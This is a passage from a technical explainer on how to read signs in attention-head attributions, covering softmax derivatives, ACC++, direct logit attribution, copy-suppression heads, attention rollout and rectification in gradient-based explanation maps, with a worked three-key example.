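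$$\frac{d\alpha_j}{dt} = \alpha_j (1 - \alpha_j) \big( c_j - \bar{c}_{\text{others}} \big)$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\text{others}}$ is the average over the remaining keys, weighted by their attention. The product $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the key has half the attention. It is 0.13 at A's weight of 0.844 and 0.01 at a weight of 0.99, and it also approaches 0 as the weight does. A small change to a key's score therefore has little effect when the key has almost all the attention or almost none. As the match term disappears, A's weight falls towards one half, where the same change in score has a larger effect, so the total loss is larger than predicted.

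Because of saturation, the more completely a term suppresses a competing key, the less of that suppression the derivative captures. Suppose the third term were -10 at C instead of -2.5. C's weight would be practically zero, so C would contribute almost nothing to the term's average, and the predicted effect on A would drop to 0.0002. Yet removing the whole term would still raise C's weight and reduce A's from 0.881 to 0.665.

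For the removal of a whole term, a positive centred contribution is more trustworthy than a negative one. The weight after removal is

$$\alpha_j' = \frac{\alpha_j e^{-c_j}}{\sum_k \alpha_k e^{-c_k}}$$

Because the exponential function is convex, the denominator is never smaller than $e^{-\bar{c}}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the weighted average of the term over all keys. Removing the term therefore lowers a key's weight if $c_j$ is above that average, but can raise or lower it if $c_j$ is below. Suppose three keys have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the term's values are 3, 1 and -3. The middle key's centred contribution is -1.2, so a slightly stronger term would lower its weight. Removing the term also lowers it, from 0.10 to 0.02, because nearly all the weight moves to the third key.

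### From one score to the whole row

Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella of Boston University have moved towards this comparative reading in three stages. All three versions of their method split scores along the singular directions of a head's query-key matrix. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) give some justification for that choice in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. In a toy model with 20 known features, they trained a head to attend when one particular feature was present at the query and another at the key. The head's strongest pair of singular directions lined up with those two features. But the toy head's training target was made of exactly such feature pairs, so the result supports the choice less strongly for heads in real models. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they confirmed only an indirect prediction, that a few singular directions should account for most of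 a score.

In the 2024 version, Franco and Crovella looked at one score by itself. They treated the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less as noise and kept the rest, which were always the largest positive terms. They usually kept 20 or fewer, and often two or three. At key A of the example, this rule keeps the match term of +1 and the shared term of +2, even though the shared term has no effect on attention, and discards the third term of -0.5, which does affect attention.

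Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, introduced the next version, attention-causal communication or ACC. The aim was to find the smallest set of earlier components, writing into the smallest set of directions, without which a head would not have attended to a given key. Softmax makes this hard to calculate, so they replaced it with a linear surrogate. As Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, define it, this "relative attention" is the key's score minus the plain average of the other keys' scores:

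$$r_j = s_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} s_k$$

where $n$ is the number of keys. For A, the shared term contributes 0, the match term +1.5 and the third term +1. ACC therefore already cancelled constants and gave the third term the right sign. What it lacks is the weighting. If C's score were -4.5 instead of -0.5, B's relative attention would be +1.5, because B would be well above the average of A and C. A would still hold 88 percent of the attention and B only 12. One strong competitor is enough to deprive a key of attention, and a plain average can hide it behind several weak ones.

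ACC++, the 2026 version, calculates the softmax itself. For one head, one query and one key that receives a high weight, it works as follows.

1. Split the query position's residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Project every output onto every singular direction of the head. Each pair of a component and a direction is one candidate. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, with 143 earlier heads and feed-forward layers and 64 directions, this makes more than 9,000 candidates.
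3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every key, not only the chosen one.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the chosen key's weight, using integrated gradients. This technique scales all the scores up together from zero to their actual values and averages the softmax derivative along the way.
5. Remove the highest-ranked candidate, recompute the weight, and continue until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

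The same procedure works for the key side, where removing a candidate means removing what one component wrote in one direction at every key position, so the competitors' scores change too. Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight each key would have under equal attention. To trace a whole computation, they start with the components that directly affect the output of interest and repeat the search back through the layers.

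Averaging from zero largely solves the saturation problem because all weights start equal. With the example's three terms as candidates, the attributions for A are 0 for the shared term, 0.344 for the match term and 0.166 for the third. They sum to 0.510, the difference between A's weight of 0.844 and an equal share of 0.333. These attributions are much closer to the removal effects than the derivative was. In the variant with -10 at C, the third term's attribution is about 0.18, while the derivative gave 0.0002.

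### How much of the gain comes from softmax

Franco and colleagues compared the two versions on indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". The average traces were far smaller with ACC++:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
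| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

On a task about gendered pronouns, the average trace in Gemma-2 2B shrank from 121 nodes to 8.

The drop from 688 nodes to 87 is evidence for ACC++ as a whole, not for its softmax calculation alone. Franco and colleagues blame the linear surrogate for spurious components in the older traces, but ACC++ also changed the candidates. ACC chose directions and components separately, while ACC++ considers each combination on its own, so it can keep one component's output in one direction and leave out the rest. The size comparison is between the two complete methods, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

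The stopping rules differ as well. ACC selected terms that add up to the total relative attention, which at key A takes both the match term (+1.5) and the third term (+1). ACC++ selects only enough terms that removing them pushes the weight below the threshold. The threshold in the example is 1.5 times an equal share, or 0.5, and removing the match term lowers A's weight to 0.468. ACC++ therefore stops after one term, although both methods count the third term as helping A. In real models, lower thresholds also produce larger traces. Franco and colleagues chose the range of thresholds by looking at the distribution of attention weights and acknowledge that they have no principled rule for choosing it.

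There is better evidence that the smaller traces have not lost anything essential. They overlapped with reference circuits from earlier studies about as well as the ACC traces did. Removing or boosting the selected signals also changed the models' task performance substantially, and much more than doing the same to random signals.

In one trace, GPT-2 completed "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" with "Kelly". Four heads had written a signal at "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and another head had written the same signal at the final "to". A later head at that "to" attended to "Kelly" because the signals at the two positions matched. Franco and colleagues describe the signal at "to" as suppressing "Jack", but this doesn't require a negative term at "Jack". A higher score for "Kelly" would take attention away from "Jack"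 even if the score for "Jack" stayed the same. The signal's label is only suggestive because it comes from a language model that read examples of the signal.

ACC++ explains why a key received attention but does not directly explain why a head ignored a position. Still, its comparison between keys partly solves a problem that Kamath and colleagues left to manual inspection, because a term that lowers a competing key's score now appears as a positive contribution at the key that benefits.

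### Explanations that skip softmax

In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) wanted to show which words count for a text classifier's decision and which count against it. They used the attention scores from before the softmax instead of the weights, because those scores can be negative. The classifier itself still ran with softmax.

They tested the idea on BERT and DistilBERT, two older transformers, using seven datasets that included hate speech, film reviews and medical texts. For the plain version, they averaged the scores over all heads and layers and took the row for the classification token, a special token at the start of the text. Their main measure checks the signs of the scores by replacing one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and recording the change in the predicted probability. A positive score counts in the explanation's favour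 if the probability falls, and a negative score does so if it rises. Tokens with larger scores count for more.

The plain version ranked last or nearly last of ten methods in every comparison, with an average rank of 10.0 for BERT and 9.9 for DistilBERT. Ordinary attention weights, averaged in the same way, ranked 7.7 and 7.4. On hate-speech posts with BERT, the weights scored 0.455, compared with 0.133 for the raw scores. Mylonas and colleagues found that many of the explanations contained only negative values.

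Shift invariance is a likely reason. Adding a constant to all the scores of one query has no effect on the model, so a score of zero need not mean that a token is neutral. If the constant is strongly negative, every word appears to count against the decision. A second measure, which ignores signs and compares only the order of the tokens with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons, supports this explanation. A constant doesn't change that order, and on this measure the plain raw scores did about as well as the weights, with average ranks of 7.8 against 7.2 for BERT and 7.6 for both with DistilBERT.

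Mylonas and colleagues got much better results when they searched for the best combination of head, layer and way of reading the matrix for each text. For BERT, the raw scores then ranked 2.9 on the sign-based measure, close to the weights' 2.4. But the researchers had used that same measure to choose the best of 784 combinations for each text, and among so many, some will have suitable signs by luck. On the human annotations, which were not used in the choice, the raw scores still ranked behind the weights, at 5.6 against 3.6 for BERT and 5.4 against 4.4 for DistilBERT.

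Subtracting each row's average score would remove the arbitrary constant and guarantee both positive and negative values whenever the scores differ. But the signs still would not show whether a word supports or opposes the predicted class, which is what Mylonas and colleagues wanted. A positive value would mean only that the word's score in the classification token's row was above the average for that text, and the head might be attending to the word because it is evidence against the predicted class.

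## Reading signs from the effect on the output

An attention head can attend strongly to a word and thereby make the model less likely to produce it. One head in GPT-2 small does this routinely, but its attention scores and weights alone don't show this. To determine the sign of such an effect, the analyst has to account for the information the head takes from the attended position and specify which output the effect is measured on.

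### From the attended value to a logit

An output contribution, as defined earlier, is a key's attention weight multiplied by a second factor, here called the key's value effect:

$$e_j = u^{\top} W_O v_j$$

The value effect is what the head would add to the chosen output if it gave key $j$ all of its attention. When the output is the logit of a token $w$, the direction $u_w$ comes from the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into logits. Researchers call the calculation direct logit attribution. It relies on the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. Leaving normalisation aside,

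$$\text{logit}_w = u_w^{\top} x^{(0)} + \sum_{\text{heads}} u_w^{\top} h + \sum_{\text{layers}} u_w^{\top} m$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the initial vector at the last position, $h$ is the output of one head there and $m$ is the output of one feed-forward layer. Every component gets one signed number, and the numbers add up to the logit.

A head's output is a weighted sum over key positions, so its number can be split further into one number per key. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls this "DLA by source token". The calculation is simple. The pseudocode in *Who is In Charge?* (2025) projects the chosen token's direction back through each head's output matrix, takes the dot product with the value vector at every key, multiplies by the attention weight, and sums over heads and layers. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also calculates a number for every combination of layer,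 head and source position, then uses these numbers to compare the contributions of two groups of input tokens.

Leaving out normalisation usually doesn't change signs because the divisor is positive, as it is for attention scores. The learned gain on each entry can change a sign if the analyst doesn't multiply it into $u_w$ first.

A bigger restriction is that the calculation counts only a head's direct contribution, which is what its output adds to the logit without passing through later layers. If a later layer uses that output, the resulting effect on the logit is attributed to the later layer. A head with a direct contribution of -0.1 could therefore raise the logit overall.

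The target can be a neuron's activation instead of a logit. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) replaced $u$ with the input weights of a neuron in a later feed-forward layer, choosing neurons whose output favours one token. In GPT-2, they found heads that activated an "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". They counted a head as active only if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean, which excluded any head that strongly lowered the neuron's activation.

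### One logit or a difference between two

The model's output logits also go through a softmax, so adding the same number to all of them does not change any probability. A positive contribution to the logit for "Yes" therefore does not show that "Yes" became more likely, because the same vector may have raised the logit for "No" by more.

Many analysts therefore attribute the difference between two logits because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains, it equals the difference between the two log probabilities. In the formula, only $u$ changes, to $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) interprets a positive result as the component promoting the first token more than the second. A component with a positive result can still lower both logits.

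Suppose the three keys in the running example have value effects of -1, +3 and -0.3 on "Yes", and -2, +3.5 and -0.3 on "No". Key A lowers both logits but lowers "No" by more. Key B raises both but raises "No" by more. With attention weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the contributions to "Yes" are -0.844, +0.343 and -0.013, while the contributions to "Yes" minus "No" are +0.844, -0.057 and 0. The head as a whole lowers the logit for "Yes" by 0.514, yet makes "Yes" more likely relative to "No". The caption "effect on the answer" could refer to either quantity.

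### Head loadings

The head loadings of Kamath and colleagues apply the same calculation to outputs inside the model. In an attribution graph, several heads may carry information along the edge from a source feature at one position to a target feature at another, one layer later. The loading is the share that one head carries:

$$a_s \, a_t \, \big( d_t^{\top} W_O W_V d_s \big) \, \alpha_{ts}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $d_s$ and $d_t$ are their directions, and $\alpha_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The bracketed term measures how far the source direction points along the target direction after passing through the head's value and output matrices.

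The researchers compute features at every layer so that each edge passes through only one layer of heads. If an edge spanned more layers, information could travel through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains would grow exponentially with the number of layers spanned. However, computing features at every layer means that influences through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so an attribution through those layers may hold only close to the prompt under study.

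The sign of a head loading depends only on the expression in brackets, which contains only learned matrices and fixed directions. A head loading therefore has the same sign on every prompt where it isn't zero, just as a feature-feature term does.

Because of the factor $a_t$, a head that helps push a target feature's activation to zero has a loading of zero. A head's weakening effect on a feature can therefore show up in its loading only if the feature stays active.

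Loadings also don't show why the head attended. On the yellow-banana prompt, the feature for discordant statements was inactive, so the discordance heads' loadings to it were zero. The negative term for the pairing of yellow with banana appears only in the breakdown of the attention score.

### Why key C is both negative and positive

An output contribution holds the attention weights fixed and asks what each value adds. One can instead ask how the output would change if a key's attention score rose slightly and the softmax redistributed the attention. With $\bar{e} = \sum_k \alpha_k e_k$ for the head's total effect on the output, the softmax derivative from the previous section gives

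$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \, (e_j - \bar{e})$$

For the example, taking the logit for "Yes" as the output $y$:

| | Key A | Key B | Key C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 1 |
| Value effect | -1 | +3 | -0.3 | |
| Output contribution | -0.844 | +0.343 | -0.013 | -0.514 |
| Derivative with respect to the score | -0.410 | +0.401 | +0.009 | 0 |

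Key C is negative in one row and positive in the other because its value lowers the output, but by less than the head's average of -0.514. Raising C's score moves attention to C mostly from A, whose value lowers the output more, so the output goes up.

Each sign corresponds to an experiment. Setting C's value vector to zero, with the attention weights frozen, raises the output from -0.514 to -0.501, so C's value had been lowering it. Masking C, so that A and B share all the attention, lowers the output from -0.514 to -0.523, so C's presence among the keys had been raising it. This agreement between masking and the derivative is general. When the output is linear in the attention weights, the output with key $j$ minus the output without it is

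$$\frac{\alpha_j (e_j - \bar{e})}{1 - \alpha_j}$$

which is the derivative divided by a positive number.

The derivatives also give the effect of each attention-score term on the output. The match term was +1 at A, -1 at B and 0 at C. Making it slightly stronger changes the output at a rate of $(+1)(-0.410) + (-1)(+0.401) + 0$, or about -0.81. So the match term lowers the output, even though it is positive at A and increases A's attention weight. Without it, the head would give A and B equal attention and the output would be +0.918 instead of -0.514. In this example, the head lowers the logit only because of the match term, and a reader could not tell that from the term's sign at A or its effect on A's weight.

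#### The derivatives sum to zero

The zero in the last row of the table is no accident. Let $F$ be any output that depends on the scores of one query in one head only through the softmax. Adding the same number $c$ to every score leaves the attention weights alone, so

$$F(s_1 + c, \ldots, s_n + c) = F(s_1, \ldots, s_n)$$

for every $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ at $c = 0$ gives

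$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = 0$$

The proof does not require $F$ to be linear, so the result holds whatever later layers compute from the head's output. Unless every derivative is zero, at least one is negative and at least one is positive.

In a heatmap of these derivatives, red and blue therefore balance exactly within each row, for any text and output. A key can have a blue cell even if its content doesn't oppose the output. Adding 5 to each value effect in the example changes them to 4, 8 and 4.7, which makes all three output contributions positive. It also raises the average by 5, so the derivatives don't change, and A's is still -0.410. Output contributions can be positive at every key, so a map of them can look very different from a map of the derivatives for the same head.

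### Copy suppression

Negative output contributions first attracted attention in work on narrow tasks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small finds the right name in indirect object identification. "Name mover" heads attended to the right name and raised its logit, but "negative name mover" heads wrote in the opposite direction, making the model less confident in the right answer. The paper speculated that these heads might help the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

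In *Copy Suppression*, Callum McDougall and colleagues studied one of these heads, L10H7, on ordinary web text and proposed a more general account. Earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next. L10H7 then attends to the earlier occurrence of that word and writes a vector that lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, the earlier layers predict "love", and lowering its logit leaves more probability for "war".

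The 5 percent of completions on which the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of the head's reduction in the model's loss (prediction error). In 80 percent of a sample of these completions, all three steps were present: the same word was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most.

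The head's weights supported the same conclusion. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 85 percent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Most of the failures they listed were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78 percent in cases where the head gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention.

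To estimate how much of the head this explained, they deleted everything else it did. They kept its output only from the 5 percent of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages. Then they measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

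$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{divergence with only copy suppression left}}{\text{divergence with the head's whole direct effect averaged out}}$$

The result was 76.9 percent, a striking figure for a single head across general text. However, the share was only 45 percent when measured by the absolute change in loss on each completion. The same deletions preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a score of 50 percent would have been unremarkable. The test also kept the head's real attention weights for the tokens it retained. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of the query that encodes the prediction of each token, they recovered 25 percent. They reached 61 percent after adding related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. I don't think that evidence settles where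 the head attends, but the sign of what it writes is much better supported.

A negative contribution from this head is often useful. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. The head reduced the average loss over the text, although it hurt almost as many individual completions as it helped. The researchers do not know why training produces such heads.

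Negative scores also depend on positive scores elsewhere in the model. When McDougall and colleagues removed three name mover heads, later heads partly made up for the loss. Two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of this compensation because they had less of a prediction left to suppress. An analyst can add a name mover's positive contribution to a negative head's negative one, but removing either head could change the other's contribution.

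#### Later tests of negative heads

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), Campregher, Chen and colleagues tested the same head and another negative head, L11H10, on prompts containing a false statement. A typical prompt stated that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeated the sentence without the language. Both heads raised the logit of the true answer relative to that of the false one. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by five increased the number of true answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000 prompts.

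These heads appear to support facts when judged by the logit difference. Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false word in the prompt with the true one. If the heads were selectively suppressing falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference. Instead, GPT-2 gave the true answer less often, in under 90 percent of cases when the attention was multiplied by five and under 70 percent when it was multiplied by ten. The heads suppress whatever the model is likely to copy from the context, which in the original prompts was the false answer. The logit difference could not show whether a head ra
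ised the true answer's logit or lowered the false one's.

In the larger model Pythia-6.9B, even the sign of the difference was unstable for some heads. One head supported the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its difference averaged 0.03 over the whole dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a researcher looking only at averages would probably have ignored it.

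Suppression can also implement a task's rules. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a head in a model that places digits in a grid of cells, as in Sudoku. The head attends to digits already placed in a group of columns. If a digit is present in a column, the head lowers that digit's logit in every cell of that column and slightly raises it in the group's other columns. If the digit is missing from the column, the head raises its logit there. So when the head attends strongly to a 7 and lowers the logit for 7, it is correctly ruling out a repeated digit.

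### Attribution from zero attention

Direct contributions stop at the first non-linear layer. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, proposed a method that follows the effect of an attention weight through the rest of the model. They applied it to BERT after fine-tuning it to classify text. (They use "attention score" for what is here called an attention weight.)

Take one layer, and let $A$ contain the attention weights of all its heads. Multiply all of them by a number $t$, and increase $t$ from 0 to 1, recording the gradient of the chosen output $F$ along the way. The attribution for head $h$ is

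$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial A_h} \, dt$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. In practice Hao and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 evenly spaced values of $t$. A positive entry means that, averaged over this path, a larger weight between the two positions raised $F$, for example the probability of the right class. A negative entry means that it lowered $F$. By the chain rule, all the entries for the layer sum to $F(A) - F(0)$, the difference between the output with the layer's attention and the output without it.

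For an output that is linear in the weights, the gradient is the same all along the path, so the method returns the output contributions, which are -0.844, +0.343 and -0.013 in the example. The integral matters when a non-linear step follows. Suppose the head's total effect goes into a unit that adds 0.3 and replaces any negative result with zero. At the actual weights, the sum is -0.214, so the unit outputs 0. A tiny change in any weight has no effect on this output, so attention times gradient is zero for all three keys. But the unit outputs 0.3 at zero attention, so the head has switched it off. The integrated attributions are -0.493, +0.200 and -0.007. They sum to the change of -0.3, and A's is correctly the largest in size, since A is mainly responsible.

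The experiments support using the method to find attention that matters. In one example, BERT judged whether two sentences contradicted each other. The largest attention weights were to and from a separator token, but these received little attribution. A link between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other received the most. Accuracy stayed near 97 percent when the researchers kept only the two heads per layer with the highest attributions, and collapsed when they removed those two. They also attacked the model with the word patterns that had the highest attributions. Adding one pattern to a premise cut the model's accuracy on entailment examples from 82.87 to 0.8 percent.

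All of this evidence concerns large positive values. Hao and colleagues ranked heads by the largest entry in each head's matrix and kept only links with positive attributions in their tree diagrams of information flow. These tests therefore do not directly support relying on a negative entry.

#### A state that softmax cannot produce

The path begins with all attention weights at zero, which Hao and colleagues describe as the state in which tokens do not attend to each other. No set of attention scores produces this state, because softmax weights always sum to 1. The weights sum to 0.5 halfway along the path and to 1 only at the end. Almost all the gradients in the average therefore come from inputs that the later layers never receive in normal use. With non-linear layers, the model's behaviour on these inputs may not resemble its behaviour on real text.

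Even in a linear model, the baseline affects what the sign means. If a head's value effect is +2 at every key, the head adds 2 to the output no matter where it attends, so the score derivatives are all zero. Attribution from a zero-attention baseline still gives every key a positive number, proportional to its attention weight. Those numbers are a fair description of what the head adds to the output, but they are not evidence that the model benefited from attending to one key rather than another.

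Starting from equal attention avoids impossible states, since every mixture of equal weights and the actual weights also sums to 1. But the attribution then measures the change from equal attention instead of zero attention, which can reverse its sign. In the example, B's weight falls from 0.333 to 0.114 along this path. Because B's value raises the output, its attribution is now $(0.114 - 0.333) \times 3$, or about -0.66, compared with +0.343 when starting from zero attention. The attention B receives still raises the output, but by about 0.66 less than an equal share would.

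Zero attention is easier to defend as a baseline for measuring what the layer's heads contribute. Softmax never produces all-zero weights, but blocking the heads' outputs is a possible intervention, and $F(A) - F(0)$ measures exactly what that intervention changes. A question about where a head should attend requires a comparison with another way of distributing the same total attention.

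## Removing negative contributions before combining layers

Self-attention attribution produces a separate signed map for each layer, but users usually want one map over the input's words or image patches. Two influential methods for combining the layers first set negative contributions to zero, a step called rectification.

The argument for rectification is that the map should show evidence supporting the model's answer. Suppose a photo shows a cat and a dog, and a user asks which parts led the model to answer "cat". If a patch contributes positively through one head and negatively through another, adding the two can leave the patch blank, even though it supplied evidence for "cat". Multiplying across layers can be more misleading, because the product of two negative scores is positive, so evidence against "cat" appears as support. Removing negative contributions before these steps prevents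 both errors.

### Attention rollout, which has no signs

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace information from the last layer back to the input tokens. They average the attention weights of all heads in a layer to get a matrix $\bar{A}^{(l)}$, mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ (which stands for the content that each position keeps in the residual stream), and multiply the layers together:

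$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Each entry of $R$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from one input token to one final position, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. No entry is negative and every row sums to 1, so a row looks like a set of proportions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that rollout describes propagation through the attention weights, not the exact evolution of the model's hidden states.

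Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an unknown-word marker and recorded the effect on the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, rollout had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, compared with 0.29 for raw attention weights.

But a share does not show which answer a word supports. In a sentence about an article on large systems, rollout gave fairly high weights to both "article" and "systems", although "article" calls for a singular verb and "systems" suggests a plural one. In the three-key example, one layer of rollout would give key A a share of 0.422, half its attention weight, even though A's value lowers the logit for "Yes".

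In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf object mainly that rollout can't distinguish positive from negative contributions, so it can report high relevance where the two should have cancelled. Rollout also produces the same map whichever class the user asks about. The method remains in use, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it while acknowledging this limitation.

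### Where the negatives become zero

Chefer and colleagues called their alternative Transformer Attribution. It keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights with numbers that depend on the chosen class. For each layer $b$, they calculate

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot \rho^{(b)}\big)^+\Big]$$

where $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the class's output with respect to the attention weights and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The relevance $\rho^{(b)}$ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs of each layer, working backwards. The superscript plus sign replaces negative values with zero.

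Their second method, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, also published in 2021, uses the attention weights themselves instead of the relevance:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Here $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the second formula updates it layer by layer. (The method has further rules for models in which text attends to images or the reverse.)

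Both methods set negative scores to zero within each head before averaging over heads. If two heads have +0.6 and -0.4 for the same pair of positions, the result is 0.3, whereas averaging first would give 0.1. If they have +0.4 and -0.6, the result is 0.2, so a pair that counts against the class on balance still enters the map as support. Chefer and colleagues had objected that rollout lets contributions accumulate when they should cancel. Their remedy stops negative contributions from accumulating as support, but it also stops them from cancelling positive ones.

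The two methods differ in what they discard. Attention weights are never negative, so the generic method removes an entry only when its gradient is negative. In Transformer Attribution the relevance can also be negative, so an entry survives when its gradient and relevance are both negative. But Transformer Attribution has already dropped some negative terms by then, because its rule for ordinary linear layers passes relevance back only through nonnegative products of input and weight.

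### How much of the improvement comes from rectification

Chefer and colleagues tested both methods on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They masked the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet photos in order of relevance and tracked the model's accuracy. With the most relevant pixels masked first, a good map makes accuracy fall quickly, so the area under the accuracy curve should be small. With the least relevant masked first, it should be large. These are the areas, in percent, for maps of the predicted class:

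| | Raw attention | Rollout | Transformer Attribution | Generic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (lower is better) | 23.99 | 20.05 | 17.03 | 17.32 |
| Least relevant first (higher is better) | 45.55 | 53.10 | 54.16 | 54.61 |

Transformer Attribution's maps also matched the outlines of objects in 4,276 images more closely than rollout's did. The overlap, measured as the intersection of map and object divided by their union, was 62.0 percent for Transformer Attribution and 55.4 percent for rollout.

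Rectification is only one of the differences between these methods and rollout. When Chefer and colleagues replaced the gradient in Transformer Attribution with the attention weights, the overlap fell only to 59.9 percent, still well above rollout's. That version and the other variants they tried all set negatives to zero, so none of them isolates the effect of rectification. The generic method's much higher average precision on an object-detection model, 13.1 against 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, isn't evidence for rectification either, because both methods rectify.

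In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They calculated gradients with respect to the attention weights, with and without rectification, and measured how well the resulting maps overlapped with objects in photos. For LLaVA, rectification raised the overlap from 24.54 to 33.05 percent with only the last layer, and from 31.56 to 36.34 percent with all layers. The gain was 2 points for Florence-2 and only 0.65 points for PaliGemma.

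This is the best evidence that rectification helps people locate objects, though the benefit evidently depends on the model. The measure suits rectified maps because an object's outline cannot represent evidence against the object. DEX-AR also adds the layers instead of multiplying them, so the comparison does not test how multiplying layers affects signs.

The way a method combines layers may matter more than rectification. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) rectified the gradients and averaged the layers. On an image-text model, their maps had a 58.7 percent overlap with outlined objects, compared with 47.5 for the generic method and 40.6 for rollout. On a harder dataset with thousands of classes, the figures were 48.4, 5.9 and 8.8. LeGrad and the generic method both rectify, so something else must explain the gap between them. Averaging may not be the only reason, because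 LeGrad also leaves out the attention weights and calculates a separate prediction at each layer. On the harder dataset, rollout beat the generic method on two of the three model sizes, even though rollout has no signs to rectify.

Transformer Attribution is still competitive on some tasks. *CREG* (2026) compared attribution methods on spatial questions about images and found it among the strongest.

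### A path through two layers

Suppose a token changes some quantity at a middle position, and that quantity affects the output one layer later. Each step has a signed effect, and the effect of the whole path is the product of the two:

| First step | Second step | Signs kept | Rectified at each step | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| -0.5 | -0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
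| -0.5 | +0.4 | -0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the token weakens something that would have lowered the output, so it raises the output. Rectification removes this positive contribution because each step is negative on its own. Rectifying only once, after multiplying, would keep the +0.2. In the third row, the token weakens something that would have raised the output. Rectification removes this path too, so it looks the same on the map as a path with no effect. Using absolute values instead keeps all three paths but makes them look identical.

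The table supports keeping the signs if each number describes one step, as a head loading between two features does. The generic method instead multiplies numbers based on gradients, and its gradient at every layer measures the effect on the final output, so the first layer's number already includes whatever the second layer does.

Suppose a token holds the value 1. A head in the first layer passes half of it to a middle position, and a head in the second layer passes 0.4 of that to the classification token, where each unit lowers the class logit by 1. All other positions are empty. The path lowers the logit by $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The gradient times the attention weight is -0.2 in both layers, because both scores measure the same drop in the logit. Their product is +0.04, so keeping the signs makes a path that lowers the logit appear to support the class.

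Rectification gives 0 for this path, so the evidence against the class disappears from the map, but at least it doesn't turn into evidence for the class. For products of gradients like these, this is a better argument for rectification than any of the benchmark scores.

The error may often be small in practice. With the identity matrix included, two layers with signed matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$ combine as

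$$(I + M_2)(I + M_1) = I + M_1 + M_2 + M_2 M_1$$

Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients typically makes the values small. The single-layer terms can then outweigh the product $M_2 M_1$, and their signs are not affected by multiplying layers together. A token that reaches the output only through a middle position has no single-layer term to correct its sign.

### Positive, complete and absolute gradients

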